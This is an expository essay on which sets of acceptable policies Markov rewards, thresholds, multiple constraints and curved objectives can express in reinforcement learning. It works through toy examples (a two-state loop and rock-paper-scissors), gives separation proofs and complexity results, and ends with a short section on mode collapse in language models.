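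Alice can reject a single behaviour like this in any environment. She reverses the sign of the 0/−1 reward for a single accepted policy, so that each action the rejected policy prescribes gets 0 and every other action gets 1. The rejected policy gets 0, and any policy that departs from it in a state it reaches gets more than 0. The only policies she can't separate from it are those that take the same actions in every state it reaches.

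### The separating plane

On the rectangle of policies, p22 is the top right corner, and a straight line can separate it from the other three corners. The general test is Miura's condition from the previous section (Proposition 2 in that paper), which still needs a proof. Given finite lists of good and bad policies, the two sets of visitation vectors have disjoint convex hulls if and only if there are a Markov reward R and a threshold c such that every good policy has a start value of at least c and every bad policy has one below c.

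In two dimensions, the convex hull of a set of pins on a board is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. If two such areas don't overlap, a straight line can separate them. In higher dimensions, a plane takes the place of the line. Miura gets the result from a theorem in Mangasarian's *Linear and Nonlinear Separation of Patterns by Linear Programming* (1965), which is about finding a surface that separates two sets of points. The "patterns" in the title are these points, which here are visitation vectors.

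For one half of the proof, suppose the hulls share a point z and some R and c separate the policies. Since z is a weighted average of good vectors, each of which has a dot product with R of at least c, R · z is at least c. But z is also a weighted average of bad vectors, whose dot products with R are all below c, so R · z is below c, which is a contradiction.

For the other half, suppose the hulls do not meet. The usual proof, which Sherstov gives in the course handout *Separating hyperplane theorem*, starts from the two points where the sets come closest. Let g be the point in the good hull and b the point in the bad hull. Such a pair exists because each hull is closed and bounded, and the distance between them is positive because the hulls have no point in common. Now set

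R = g − b.

This is a list of one number per state–action pair, so it is a Markov reward.

No point x in the good hull can have a lower dot product with R than g has. If one did, we could move from g a small fraction t of the way towards x and stay inside the hull. The squared distance to b would become

|g − b|² + 2t × R · (x − g) + t² × |x − g|².

The middle term is negative, and for small enough t it outweighs the last one. The new point would therefore be closer to b than g is, which is impossible. In the same way, no point in the bad hull has a higher dot product with R than b has. Finally,

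R · g − R · b = |g − b|²,

which is positive. So every good policy has a start value of at least R · g, every bad policy has one of at most R · b, and any c between these two numbers works as the threshold.

In the door example, the bad hull is the single point p22. The closest point of the good hull lies on the line from p12 to p21, with weights of 0.448 and 0.552. Subtracting p22 from that point gives a reward of 2.355 for a1 and −2.355 for a2 in s0, and 2.617 for a1 and −2.617 for a2 in s1. Under this reward, p11 gets 24.793, p12 and p21 get 0, and p22 gets −24.793. These rewards are less tidy than Alice's 1 and 0, but the construction requires no guessing and would also work in an environment too large to draw.

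### Touching the shape or cutting through it

Any reward that exactly realises a set also realises it with a threshold, which Miura sets at the highest start value any policy achieves. The converse fails because exact realisation restricts where the plane can go. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) includes the standard result that the visitation vectors of all policies, including stochastic ones, form the convex hull of the deterministic policies' vectors. The optimal policies under a reward are the points of this shape furthest in the reward's direction. The plane through them touches the shape from outside, at a corner or along an edge or larger flat face, whereas the plane for a threshold may cut through the middle.

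In the loop, Alice can exactly realise nine sets: the rectangle's four corners, its four sides, and the whole rectangle, which is optimal when the reward is 0 everywhere. With a threshold she can also exclude any one corner, which adds four sets. That makes 13 of the 15 sets, all except the two diagonals.

Abel and colleagues found a similar gap when they tested 200 random sets of policies per setting in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In many cases they could find a reward that ranked the good policies above the bad ones, but none that made all the good policies optimal.

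### One reward, several sets

A threshold reward ranks p12 and p21 above p22, but a perfect maximiser still follows only p11. Under Alice's 1/0 reward, the robot closes both doors every time, though she would have been content with just one closed.

She can't avoid this by choosing different rewards. To rank p12 above p22, the reward for a1 in s0 must be higher than the reward for a2, because the two policies differ only in s0. To rank p21 above p22, the same must hold in s1. Any reward function that meets both conditions makes p11 the only optimal policy.

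These are also exactly the conditions under which p11 is the only optimal policy. So the rewards that realise "anything but p22" with a threshold are the same rewards that exactly realise "only p11". An agent that receives only the reward cannot tell which of the two Alice meant.

With the 1/0 reward, a threshold of 4 accepts three policies, a threshold of 5 accepts p11 and p12, and a threshold of 6 accepts only p11. The 1/0 reward therefore expresses all three sets under the threshold definition, which Abel and Ho use. Under exact realisation, each reward expresses only one set, the set of its optimal policies.

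In larger environments, a maximiser can leave even more of the acceptable set unused. Suppose there are four states and three actions, every policy visits every state, and Alice rejects one of the 81 deterministic policies. Under the turned-round reward, the optimal policies are the 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 that avoid the rejected policy's action in every state. The other 64 acceptable policies are suboptimal, even though Alice objected only to the combination of all four actions.

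Exact realisation wouldn't make Bob use every policy in a set either. It gives him no reason to prefer one acceptable policy to another, but he still has to choose one, and a program that breaks ties by taking the first action on its list will choose the same one every time. If Alice wants variety, she has to ask for it separately.

Whether this matters depends on what Alice wants the set for. Abel and colleagues suggest counting the task as solved when Bob finds any acceptable policy. By that standard, a robot that always closes both doors has succeeded. The ranking of p12 and p21 matters if training stops early or gets stuck, since Bob's policy is then acceptable unless it is the worst of the four.

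### Stopping at "good enough"

The other kind of agent that might use p12 or p21 doesn't try to maximise. Researchers call this satisficing. In the standard description, which *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) applies to single actions, the agent explores until it finds an action whose value is above a set level, then keeps choosing it.

Suppose Bob does this with whole policies, trying the four deterministic ones in random order with a minimum of 4. He is equally likely to settle on p11, p12 or p21, and never settles on p22. Alice's set seems to describe this behaviour. But it depends on Bob knowing the minimum, which an ordinary reward maximiser is never given. It also depends on the order of his search, because if he always tries p11 first, he always stops there.

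Stuart Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that an agent able to modify itself may not remain content with "good enough", because maximising expected utility will reach any achievable minimum and may be the easiest way for such an agent to do so. A commenter gave an example in which it is the only way. A contestant wants at least 9 paperclips on average. A coin toss leads either to 8 paperclips or to an offer of 9, which the contestant can refuse in order to get 10. A contestant who accepts anything that meets the target will take the 9 and average 8.5, while one who maximises will wait for the 10 and average 9.

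The example depends on the contestant judging each offer as it comes. Bob applies his minimum to a complete policy, so in the loop he can settle on p21 and has no need to change. Armstrong's basic point still holds, because p11 also meets the minimum, and the minimum gives Bob no reason to prefer p21.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that aims for a range of expected totals instead of the maximum, to avoid the extreme or nonsensical actions that maximising a badly specified reward can produce. With a single measure, the agent works out the lowest and highest totals it can still expect from each state. It then picks an action freely and, if that action would take the expected total out of the range, mixes in another action that brings it back. The free choice leaves room for other considerations,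 such as avoiding side effects. The method applies to environments in which the agent never returns to a state, so the loop would have to end after a fixed number of steps, with each step counted as a new state.

An agent that aims for an expected total can satisfy Alice's threshold in a way she didn't intend. It could toss a coin once at the start, then follow p11 on heads and p22 on tails. Its expected total in the loop is 5, which is above a minimum of 4, but half the time it leaves both doors open for good.

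No other reward or threshold fixes this. As shown in the different-actions task, the average of p11 and p22 is the same point as the average of p12 and p21, so the coin-tosser passes any threshold that p12 and p21 both pass. Alice's threshold separates the deterministic policies correctly, but it protects her only if Bob follows one of them.

### Asking only that near-optimal policies be acceptable

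If Alice trusts Bob to get close to the optimum, she can require much less. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022) requires only that every near-optimal deterministic policy be admissible, meaning acceptable, and admissible policies don't have to be near-optimal. The agent in the paper's model may choose any deterministic policy whose start value is within a fixed tolerance of the best, and the designer prepares for the worst choice.

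A reward realises a set of policies with a threshold if, for some tolerance, the near-optimal policies are exactly the acceptable ones. Banihashem and colleagues require only that every near-optimal policy be acceptable.

This makes the different-actions task possible. Alice picks p12 and uses the 0/−1 reward for it. The next-best policy, p11, is 4.737 below the optimum, so an agent with a tolerance of 1 can choose only p12. The other accepted policy, p21, comes last with −10, which this criterion allows.

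The same approach works for every non-empty set, as long as admissibility depends only on what a policy does in states it reaches. Alice picks one acceptable policy and scales up its 0/−1 reward until every policy that behaves differently falls outside the tolerance. For the two-state loop, the three criteria compare as follows:

| Acceptable set | Number of sets | Exact | Threshold | Near-optimal policies acceptable |
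|---|---|---|---|---|
| One policy | 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two policies that differ in one state | 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two policies that differ in both states | 2 | No | No | Yes |
| Three policies | 4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| All four policies | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Since the weaker criterion can always be met, Banihashem and colleagues study how to meet it by modifying an existing reward. Their designer wants to change the reward as little as possible while keeping the agent's performance under the original reward high. Finding the best such change is computationally hard.

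Performance matters too, because an admissible policy can be useless. In one test environment, an agent has to reach a goal without stepping on the edge of a cliff. One method produced a reward that kept the agent away from the edge, but the agent only moved back and forth between the start and the square below it. The paper's own algorithm led the agent to the goal by a longer, safer path.

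## Two rewards with minimum levels

Alice can convey the different-actions task by giving Bob two rewards and a minimum level for each. In Miura's solution for the two-state loop, each use of a2 earns 1 on the first reward and −1 on the second, while a1 earns 0 on both. A policy is acceptable if its start value is at least 2 on the first reward and at least −8 on the second.

The start value on the first reward is the discounted number of times Bob takes a2, and the start value on the second reward is the negative of that number.

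| Policy | First reward (minimum 2) | Second reward (minimum −8) | Reaches both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| p11 | 0 | 0 | No, too low on the first |
| p12 | 4.737 | −4.737 | Yes |
| p21 | 5.263 | −5.263 | Yes |
| p22 | 10 | −10 | No, too low on the second |

The first minimum level rules out policies that use a2 too little, and the second rules out policies that use it too much. On the rectangle of policies, these minimums are two parallel lines. One cuts off the corner p11, the other cuts off p22, and the accepted corners lie between them. Alice can set the first minimum anywhere above 0 and up to 4.737, and the second anywhere above −10 and up to −5.263.

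She can't replace the two rewards with a weighted sum, a common way to handle several objectives. With weights of v and w, a policy's start value is (v − w) times its discounted number of uses of a2. So p22 is optimal if v is larger, p11 is optimal if w is larger, and all four policies tie if the weights are equal. No weights can work, because a weighted sum of Markov rewards is itself a Markov reward.

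### When several rewards are enough

Miura's Proposition 1 covers any finite lists of accepted and rejected policies, including stochastic ones. Alice can separate the two lists with some number of rewards with minimum levels if and only if no rejected policy's visitation vector lies in the convex hull of the accepted policies' vectors. She never needs more rewards than there are rejected policies.

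For one half of the proof, suppose that some rewards and minimum levels separate the accepted policies from the rejected ones. Any point in the accepted hull is a weighted average of accepted vectors, so its dot product with each reward is the same weighted average of accepted start values. Those values all reach the minimum level for that reward, so their average does too. A rejected policy whose vector is in the hull would therefore reach every minimum level, which contradicts the assumption.

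For the other half, suppose that no rejected vector lies in the accepted hull. The convex hull of a single rejected vector is the vector itself, so the construction from the previous section gives a plane that separates it from all the accepted vectors. This plane defines a reward and a minimum level. Alice does this for every rejected policy and uses all the rewards together. Each accepted policy then reaches every minimum level, and each rejected policy falls below at least the level constructed for it.

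A single reward requires that the convex hulls of the accepted and rejected policies not meet, but with several rewards the hulls may cross, as long as no rejected policy is inside the accepted hull. In the different-actions set, for example, the two diagonals of the rectangle cross in the middle, but neither p11 nor p22 lies on the diagonal from p12 to p21.

Miura takes the condition from *Polyhedral Separability through Successive LP* (Astorino and Gaudioso, 2002), which studies how to enclose one set of points in a flat-sided convex region that excludes another. Each flat side corresponds to one of Alice's rewards.

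### Every consistent set of deterministic policies

If all the policies are deterministic, the condition holds whenever Alice's choice is consistent, meaning that no accepted policy has the same visitation vector as a rejected one (Miura's Corollary 1). This is because each deterministic policy's visitation vector is a corner of the set of all visitation vectors, and a corner is never an average of other points in the set.

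The 0/−1 reward for a rejected policy p gives a short proof that p's visitation vector can't be a weighted average of accepted policies' vectors. The highest start value under this reward is 0, and only policies with p's vector reach it. By consistency, Alice accepts none of these policies, so every accepted policy has a negative start value. Any weighted average of the accepted policies' vectors therefore also gives a negative value, while p's vector gives 0.

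Alice can also use this argument to choose her rewards. For each rejected policy, she makes one reward by reversing the signs, as in the previous section, and sets its minimum to the lowest start value of any accepted policy. For the different-actions set, one reward gives 1 for each a2 and the other gives 1 for each a1, both with a minimum of 4.737. These are nearly Miura's rewards. Adding 1 to every entry of Miura's second reward makes it give 1 for each a1 and raises its minimum from −8 to 2.

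All 15 non-empty sets of policies in the loop are consistent, so Alice can realise all of them with several thresholds. With one threshold she can realise only 13, and she can realise only nine of them exactly.

The corollary is less useful than it looks from these numbers, because it uses one reward per rejected policy, and Alice has to know all of those policies before she can write the rewards. She might do better with a few well-chosen rewards, but for some sets of policies a few aren't enough, as a later example shows.

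### Coin tosses that pass

Miura's levels separate the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones among the four deterministic policies, but Bob may also act at random. Suppose he tosses a fair coin in each state to decide between a1 and a2. His expected discounted count of a2 is then 5, so his start values are 5 and −5, and he passes both tests. Yet on half of his trips from s0 to s1 he takes the same action in both states, which is what Alice wanted to prevent.

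The coin-tosser from the previous section, who tosses once at the start to choose between p11 and p22, gets the same start values. The coin toss is worse for Alice, because Bob is certain to follow a policy she rejects.

Adding rewards or making the levels stricter can't exclude either kind of coin toss while still allowing both p12 and p21. Both kinds produce the average of p12 and p21, so, as with a single threshold, they meet every level that p12 and p21 both meet.

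The existence of a memoryless counterpart to the single toss at the start follows from a general result, which Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018) cite in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*. For a fixed start, every policy, including those that use coin tosses or remember the past, has a memoryless counterpart with the same expected discounted visits.

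Alice can at least reduce the number of stochastic policies that pass. 84% of the rectangle's area lies between Miura's two lines. If she raises the minimums to 4.737 and −5.263, the highest levels the accepted policies still meet, that falls to 10%. With a different pair of rewards, only the diagonal from p12 to p21 passes. The first reward gives 0.9 for a2 in s0 and 1 for a2 in s1, with a minimum of 4.737. The second is the same reward with its signs reversed and a minimum of −4.737. She can't shrink the region any further, and the fair coin still passes because it is the diagonal's midpoint.

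The minimum levels can also apply to each run instead of to the average over runs. Rodriguez-Soto (2026) explains when each approach is appropriate in *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*. Averages suit a commuter who cares about travel time over many months, but a patient who can choose a treatment only once cares about the single outcome.

Under this stricter test, Bob's coin toss at the start always fails. Each run earns either 0 on both rewards or 10 and −10, and either result falls below one of Miura's minimum levels. Tossing a coin in every state is harder to catch. Bob's discounted count of a2 then has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 1.15, so by Chebyshev's inequality at least 85% of runs stay between 2 and 8. Miura's rewards count how often Bob takes a2, and a run can have an acceptable count without the pattern Alice wants.

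If Bob can follow only deterministic policies, the problem disappears in finite environments but can still occur in continuous ones. Feinberg and Piunovskiy study environments in which each individual state always has zero probability of coming next. They prove that, for any policy and any finite list of bounded rewards, some deterministic policy has the same expected totals. So if a randomized policy reaches all of Alice's levels, some deterministic policy does too.

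### Reaching a level and maximising a reward

Miura's levels give Bob nothing to maximise, unlike the full constrained problem in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020).

Restoring the maximisation can lead Bob to choose policies other than those Alice had in mind. Suppose he maximises the first reward while still meeting both minimum levels. He will take a2 as often as the second level allows, which is 8 discounted times. He can do this by always taking a2 in s0 and taking it in s1 with probability 58%. He then takes a2 in both states on 58% of his trips. If he may use only deterministic policies, he chooses p21, which is acceptable, and has no reason to choose p12.

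Alice could instead ask Bob to maximise his safety margin, the smaller of the two amounts by which he exceeds the minimum levels. Both accepted policies have a margin of 2.737. But flipping a fair coin in each state gives a margin of 3, the highest possible, so Bob would prefer that to either accepted policy.

Alice can therefore use the two rewards to test a finished deterministic policy. To train Bob, she would also need a way to search for a policy that passes, and if the search includes stochastic policies, it may well stop at a mixture.

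### Pareto-optimal policies

Miura also mentions defining acceptable policies as those that are Pareto-optimal across several rewards, with no minimum levels, but leaves this to future work. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every reward and better on at least one. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy dominates it. Alice could then ask for rewards under which the Pareto-optimal policies are exactly the ones she accepts.

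If we compare only deterministic policies in the two-state loop, we can work out directly which sets of them she can realise in this way. Miura's own two rewards don't work for the different-actions set. Whenever one policy does better than another on one reward, it does worse on the other, so all four policies are Pareto-optimal.

No other rewards work either. With finitely many policies, every policy that isn't Pareto-optimal is dominated by one that is, so either p12 or p21 would have to dominate p11. Suppose p12 does. The two differ only in s1, so changing a1 to a2 there improves at least one start value and lowers none. The same change turns p21 into p22, so p22 dominates p21, which Alice wanted to be Pareto-optimal. If p21 dominates p11, the same argument about s0 shows that p22 dominates p12.

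Alice can still use this approach to accept every policy but one. To reject only p22, she can set the two rewards as follows:

| Action | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| a1 in either state | 0 | 0 |
| a2 in s0 | −2 | 1 |
| a2 in s1 | 1 | −2 |

The start values are 0 and 0 for p11, 4.737 and −9.474 for p12, −10.526 and 5.263 for p21, and −5.789 and −4.211 for p22. So p11 dominates p22, and no policy dominates p11, p12 or p21.

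Alice can reject any other single policy in the same way by renaming actions. She can also realise the nine exactly realisable sets, because with one reward "Pareto-optimal" means "optimal". That makes 13 sets, the same ones that a single threshold can realise. Minimum levels are therefore more expressive than Pareto optimality in this environment.

Rodriguez-Soto studies the related question of when a utility function that combines several rewards can represent a preference between policies. The paper gives sufficient conditions for some utility function to have the same top-ranked policies as the preference.

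### How many rewards Alice needs

Alice often needs fewer than one reward per rejected policy. If she accepts only p22, for example, she rejects three policies but needs only one reward. Other sets need a great many rewards.

If the loop has d states, which Bob visits in a fixed cycle, and two actions in each, there are 2^d deterministic policies. Half that number of rewards is always enough to exclude the ones Alice rejects, because the policies form pairs that differ only in s0, and each pair needs at most one reward. If Alice rejects both policies in a pair, one reward can exclude them together by giving 0 for both actions in s0 and for the actions the two policies share elsewhere, and 1 for every other action. If she rejects only one, a reward can exclude that policy alone.

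Some sets need all of these rewards. Suppose Alice accepts exactly the policies that take a2 in an odd number of states. Any two rejected policies differ in an even number of states, so in at least two. Swapping their actions in one of those states makes both acceptable without changing their average visitation vector. If a reward put both rejected policies below its minimum level, the two accepted policies would therefore also have an average value below that level. But both accepted policies must reach the level, so no reward can exclude more than one rejected policy.

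With two states, this task is the different-actions task, and it takes two rewards. With ten states, it takes 512 rewards. A person can state the task in one short sentence, so the number of rewards is a poor measure of how complicated Alice's wishes are.

The policies in this larger loop are the corners of a d-dimensional box, and mathematicians have studied how many planes it takes to separate some corners of a cube from the rest. In *Efficient MIP Techniques for Computing the Relaxation Complexity*, Averkov, Hojny and Schymura (2022) attribute the limit of 2^(d−1) planes to Robert Jeroslow. They also cite Stefan Weltge's result that most sets of corners need at least 2^d/(c × d³) planes, where c is a constant. So for most sets Alice could choose, the number of rewards she needs grows almost as fast as the number of policies.

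### Finding the fewest rewards

Alice can check whether some number of rewards is enough by using a linear program to test, for each rejected policy, whether its vector lies in the accepted hull. Linear programs optimise a weighted sum subject to linear constraints, and computers solve them quickly. A single linear program can also test whether one reward is enough.

Deciding whether two rewards are enough is much harder. Megiddo (1988) proved in *On the Complexity of Polyhedral Separability* that this problem is NP-complete for points in any number of dimensions. No known method solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

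Megiddo's proof turns logic puzzles into sets of points. Solving a puzzle means setting each variable to true or false so that a list of conditions holds. Each variable gets its own axis, with accepted points at 1/7 and −1/7 and rejected points at 1/6 and −1/6. Two planes can separate these points only if their coefficients on that axis have opposite signs and are each between 6 and 7 in size. The signs of one plane's coefficients then set each variable to true or false. One more accepted point for each condition ensures that these values satisfy it. Two planes can therefore separate all the points exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

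The result also applies to Alice's problem if her lists may include stochastic policies, even though these points are not visitation vectors. In an environment with one state and d + 1 actions, the visitation vectors fill a solid d-dimensional shape. We can shrink any arrangement of points in d dimensions until it fits inside this shape, without changing how planes can separate the points. This argument doesn't cover lists of only deterministic policies, because their vectors are always corners of the shape.

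Even getting close to the smallest number of rewards is hard. Gottlieb, Kaufman and colleagues prove this in *Learning convex polytopes with margin* (2018) by relating the problem to graph colouring, which asks for the fewest colours needed to colour the points in a network so that no two linked points match. Their construction also works in a one-state environment with one action for each point. Alice rejects every policy that always takes the same action. For each pair of actions whose points are linked, she accepts the policy that takes each action half the time.

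If two linked actions both fell below one reward's minimum level, their 50–50 mixture would too, but Alice accepts that mixture. So each reward can exclude only actions with no links between them, just as each colour can cover only unlinked points. Conversely, she can exclude any unlinked group by giving its actions a reward of −1 and all others a reward of 1, and setting the minimum at 0. She therefore needs exactly as many rewards as the network needs colours.

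There is a fast method for points in a plane, but Guo (2026), in *NP-Completeness of the Three-Dimensional Polyhedral Separation Problem*, proved that the problem is already NP-complete in three dimensions if the permitted number of planes is part of the input. Guo was motivated by bone surgery, in which a surgeon wants to remove a whole tumour with a few flat cuts and spare as much healthy bone as possible. The tumour corresponds to Alice's accepted policies, and the healthy bone to her rejected ones.

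Miura gave no algorithm but planned to develop one from Astorino and Gaudioso's method, which starts with a fixed number of planes and repeatedly solves linear programs to reduce an error function. That function is neither convex nor concave, so such a method can stop at a solution that small changes don't improve, even if a better one exists.

More recent programs can handle moderately sized cases of the same geometric problem. Averkov and colleagues compute the minimum number of planes exactly, and require each rejected point to miss a level by at least a set margin. The margin would help Alice if she could only estimate start values, since a rejected policy just below a level might otherwise seem to pass. Barbato, Ceselli and Messana (2024), in *Mathematical Programming Algorithms for Convex Hull Approximation with a Hyperplane Budget*, instead fix the number of planes in advance and let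 in as few rejected points as possible. They tested their methods on up to a few thousand points. A loop with ten states and two actions has 1,024 deterministic policies, which is within that range, but one with 20 states has 1,048,576.

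## Playing rock, paper and scissors equally often

So far Alice has accepted only deterministic policies, but sometimes she may want Bob to act at random. In rock, paper, scissors, an opponent can exploit any move that Bob favours. So suppose Alice accepts only the policy that plays each move with probability 1/3. Skalse and Abate give this as an example of a policy that no Markov reward makes uniquely optimal.

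The environment has one state, three actions and a discount of 0.9, so Bob makes 10 discounted plays. The uniform policy plays each move 3.333 discounted times. Each deterministic policy (always rock, always paper or always scissors) plays one move 10 discounted times and never plays the others. With the three counts as coordinates, the stochastic policies fill a triangle that has the deterministic policies at its corners and the uniform policy at its centre.

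### Why one reward is not enough

Write r, p and s for the rewards for rock, paper and scissors. The start value of the uniform policy is

3.333r + 3.333p + 3.333s = (10r + 10p + 10s)/3,

which is the average of the three deterministic policies' start values. An average can't be higher than every number in it, so some deterministic policy always does at least as well as the uniform one. If the uniform policy is optimal, all three deterministic policies tie with it. Then r = p = s, and every policy is optimal.

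This also rules out threshold realisation, since some rejected policy always does at least as well as the uniform policy. No reward function meets even the weak criterion of Banihashem and colleagues, which requires only that near-optimal deterministic policies be acceptable, because some deterministic policy is always optimal and Alice rejects all three.

Alice could try giving Bob a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. But if the opponent plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each, Bob's best policy is to always play paper. If the opponent plays uniformly, all of Bob's policies tie. Randomising helps Bob only against an opponent who adapts to him, and an environment with fixed probabilities and a single state has no such opponent.

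### Two thresholds or three

If Alice needs to exclude only the three deterministic policies, two thresholds are enough: at least 2 and at most 5 discounted plays of scissors. The first is a reward of 1 for scissors with a minimum return of 2, which excludes always playing rock and always playing paper. The second is a reward of −1 for scissors with a minimum return of −5, which excludes always playing scissors. Miura's Proposition 1 gives an upper bound of one reward per rejected policy, or three in this case, so the bound is not tight here.

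Policies that pass these two thresholds still cover 39% of the triangle. One of them plays rock 70% of the time and scissors 30%, and an opponent who always plays paper beats it by an average of 0.4 points per round.

Alice can exclude every other stochastic policy by using three rewards, each giving 1 for a different move, and requiring a total of at least 10/3 from each. The three totals always add up to 10, so they can all reach 10/3 only if each equals 10/3.

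| Policy | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Passes two thresholds? | Passes three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 10 | 0 | 0 | No | No |
| Always paper | 0 | 10 | 0 | No | No |
| Always scissors | 0 | 0 | 10 | No | No |
| 70% rock, 30% scissors | 7 | 0 | 3 | Yes | No |
| Uniform | 3.333 | 3.333 | 3.333 | Yes | Yes |

No two thresholds can single out the uniform policy. If both are set as high as the uniform policy can still meet, their lines pass through the centre of the triangle. Bob can then move away from the centre along the first line, in a direction that doesn't lower the second reward, and still meet both thresholds.

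Minimums of exactly 10/3 allow no deviation from equal shares, which matters if Alice can only estimate how often Bob plays each move. With minimums of 3, each move's share can vary between 30% and 40%, and only 1% of the triangle meets the minimums.

Miura's proposition covers finite lists, but here Alice rejects infinitely many policies, so a bound of one reward per rejected policy is infinite. The convex-hull condition still works as long as the accepted list is finite, because the convex hull of finitely many points has finitely many flat sides, which Alice can turn into thresholds. If she accepts infinitely many policies too, she may need infinitely many thresholds. For example, if she accepts every policy within a distance of 1 from the centre of the triangle and rejects the rest, the accepted policies form a disc, and finitely many straight lines can't form its edge.

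### Accepting the corners and rejecting the centre

Alice might also want the opposite. Suppose Bob is a program that writes dates, and the three actions are three date formats. Any format will do, as long as Bob uses only one, so Alice accepts the three deterministic policies and rejects the uniform one.

No number of thresholds can express this. Like the coin-tosser in the two-state loop, the uniform policy is an average of the accepted policies, so it meets every threshold that they all meet. Miura's result that several thresholds can realise any consistent choice doesn't apply here, because it requires the rejected policies to be deterministic too.

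### Curved objectives

Start value behaves like the height of a flat, tilted roof over the triangle, so at least one corner is always among its highest points. To make the centre the only highest point, Alice needs a function shaped more like a dome. One such function is entropy, a measure of how evenly Bob spreads his plays. If q is a move's share of the discounted plays, the entropy is

−(sum over moves of q × log q),

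where a share of 0 contributes nothing. It is 0 for each deterministic policy, 0.693 for a policy that splits its plays equally between two moves, and 1.099 for the uniform policy.

Entropy is strictly concave, so its value at an average of different points is higher than the average of its values at those points. Rotating the probabilities of any non-uniform policy among rock, paper and scissors gives two more policies with the same entropy. The average of all three is the uniform policy, which therefore has higher entropy than any of them. Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026) use the two-action version of this argument in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* to prove that the only optimal policy can be stochastic.

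Another curved objective is closer to the reason people randomise in this game. Alice gives Bob three rewards, which are his winnings against opponents who always play rock, always play paper and always play scissors. She asks him to maximise the lowest of the three start values. In order, these values are his paper plays minus his scissors plays, his scissors plays minus his rock plays, and his rock plays minus his paper plays. They add up to 0, so the lowest is at most 0, and it equals 0 only when Bob plays all three moves equally often.

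*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) studies such objectives in general. A convex MDP asks for a policy that minimises a convex function of the visitation vector, or equivalently maximises a concave one. Ordinary reward maximisation is the special case where the function is linear. Other cases include imitating an expert by matching their visitation vector, and exploring an environment by visiting its states evenly. Zahavy and colleagues proved that for some convex MDPs, no fixed Markov reward has the same optimal policies. Their example is again entropy, for which the only optimal policy may be stochastic.

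Curved objectives and thresholds can use the same rewards. Subramani and colleagues proved that any function of the visitation vector can be written as a function of several start values, if the designer may use a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state. In rock, paper, scissors, that means three rewards, one per move. Entropy combines the three start values into a single score, while the thresholds apply to each value separately.

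For the date formats, Alice needs a function that is highest at the corners, such as the sum of the squared counts, which is 100 for each deterministic policy and 33.3 for the uniform one. But a problem that maximises a convex function is not a convex MDP, and in larger environments an agent that improves its policy in small steps can get stuck at a corner that isn't the best one.

### Training with a changing reward

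The reward in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* may change during training, which reconciles the title with the paper's own impossibility result. Zahavy and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which one player sets the reward and the other finds a policy that does well under it. The first player commonly uses the slope of the objective at the average of the policies found so far.

With entropy, this gives the highest reward to the move that Bob has played least. Suppose he starts by always playing rock. Paper and scissors then have a higher reward than rock, so he switches to always playing paper, and then to always playing scissors. After three rounds, the average of his policies is uniform. All three moves then have the same reward, and the cycle can begin again. After 100 rounds, the moves' shares are 34%, 33% and 33%.

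Alice can't stop the game and keep the final reward, because at the uniform policy all three moves have the same reward, which makes every policy optimal. The changing reward leads Bob to play the three moves equally often on average, but no single reward along the way describes what Alice wants.

Milosevic and Scherf argue that many current training methods can use such a reward with little change. These methods improve the policy in small steps, and over a small step a curved objective is almost straight. Its slope at the current policy can therefore serve as the reward for the next step. Q-learning, which looks directly for the optimal policy of a fixed reward, doesn't work without changes.

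The slope of entropy is infinite for a move that Bob has never played, so Lin and colleagues add a small constant to each move's share. They also study how many trial runs an agent needs when it has to learn how the environment works. In environments with a suitable linear structure, one of their methods needs a number of runs that grows as 1/ε² to come within ε of the best value, apart from an error that depends on which policies the method can represent. Halving ε takes about four times as many runs, the same rate as for comparable methods in ordinary reinforcement learning.

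Alice still has to choose the right curve. In *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a policy against a set of possible objectives, in case the designer has specified the wrong one.

### Equal counts can still be predictable

The uniform policy is the only memoryless policy with equal counts. If Bob can remember his earlier moves, he can reach the same counts without randomness by always playing the move with the lowest discounted count so far. This gives rock, paper, scissors, scissors, paper, rock, scissors and so on.

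This brings every count to exactly 10/3. At step t, the remaining plays have a total weight of 10 × 0.9^t. The count furthest below 10/3 is short by at least a third of that weight, which is more than the 0.9^t that the next play adds. So no count exceeds 10/3, and the shortfalls shrink to 0 with the remaining weight. An opponent who works out the rule wins every round, but Bob still passes all three thresholds and has the maximum entropy.

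Choosing one of the three deterministic policies at random and keeping to it forever also gives equal expected counts. In the date format example, Alice wants a program that chooses this way, but the sum of squares of its expected counts is 33.3, the same as for a program that picks a new format every time.

Lin and colleagues point to work by Mirco Mutti and colleagues on the difference between scoring the average visits over many runs and averaging the scores of individual runs. The second method solves the date problem. A program that picks one format and keeps it scores 100 on every run, while one that picks a new format each time averages 36.8. In rock, paper, scissors, however, the second method does worse than the first because it ranks the predictable sequence above truly random play. The predictable sequence has the maximum entropy on every run, while random play averages slightly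 less because its counts vary by chance.

### Language models that repeat one answer

The same problem arises on a larger scale in language models. Training a model only to maximise expected reward often leaves it with a few high-reward answers, while equally valid ones disappear (*Forty Shades of Blue*, 2026).

*Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) proves that if the objective measures only correctness, any way of dividing probability among the correct answers is optimal, including always giving the same one. Adding a term for novelty makes the optimal policy give some probability to every kind of correct answer and, in a symmetric case, the same probability to each.

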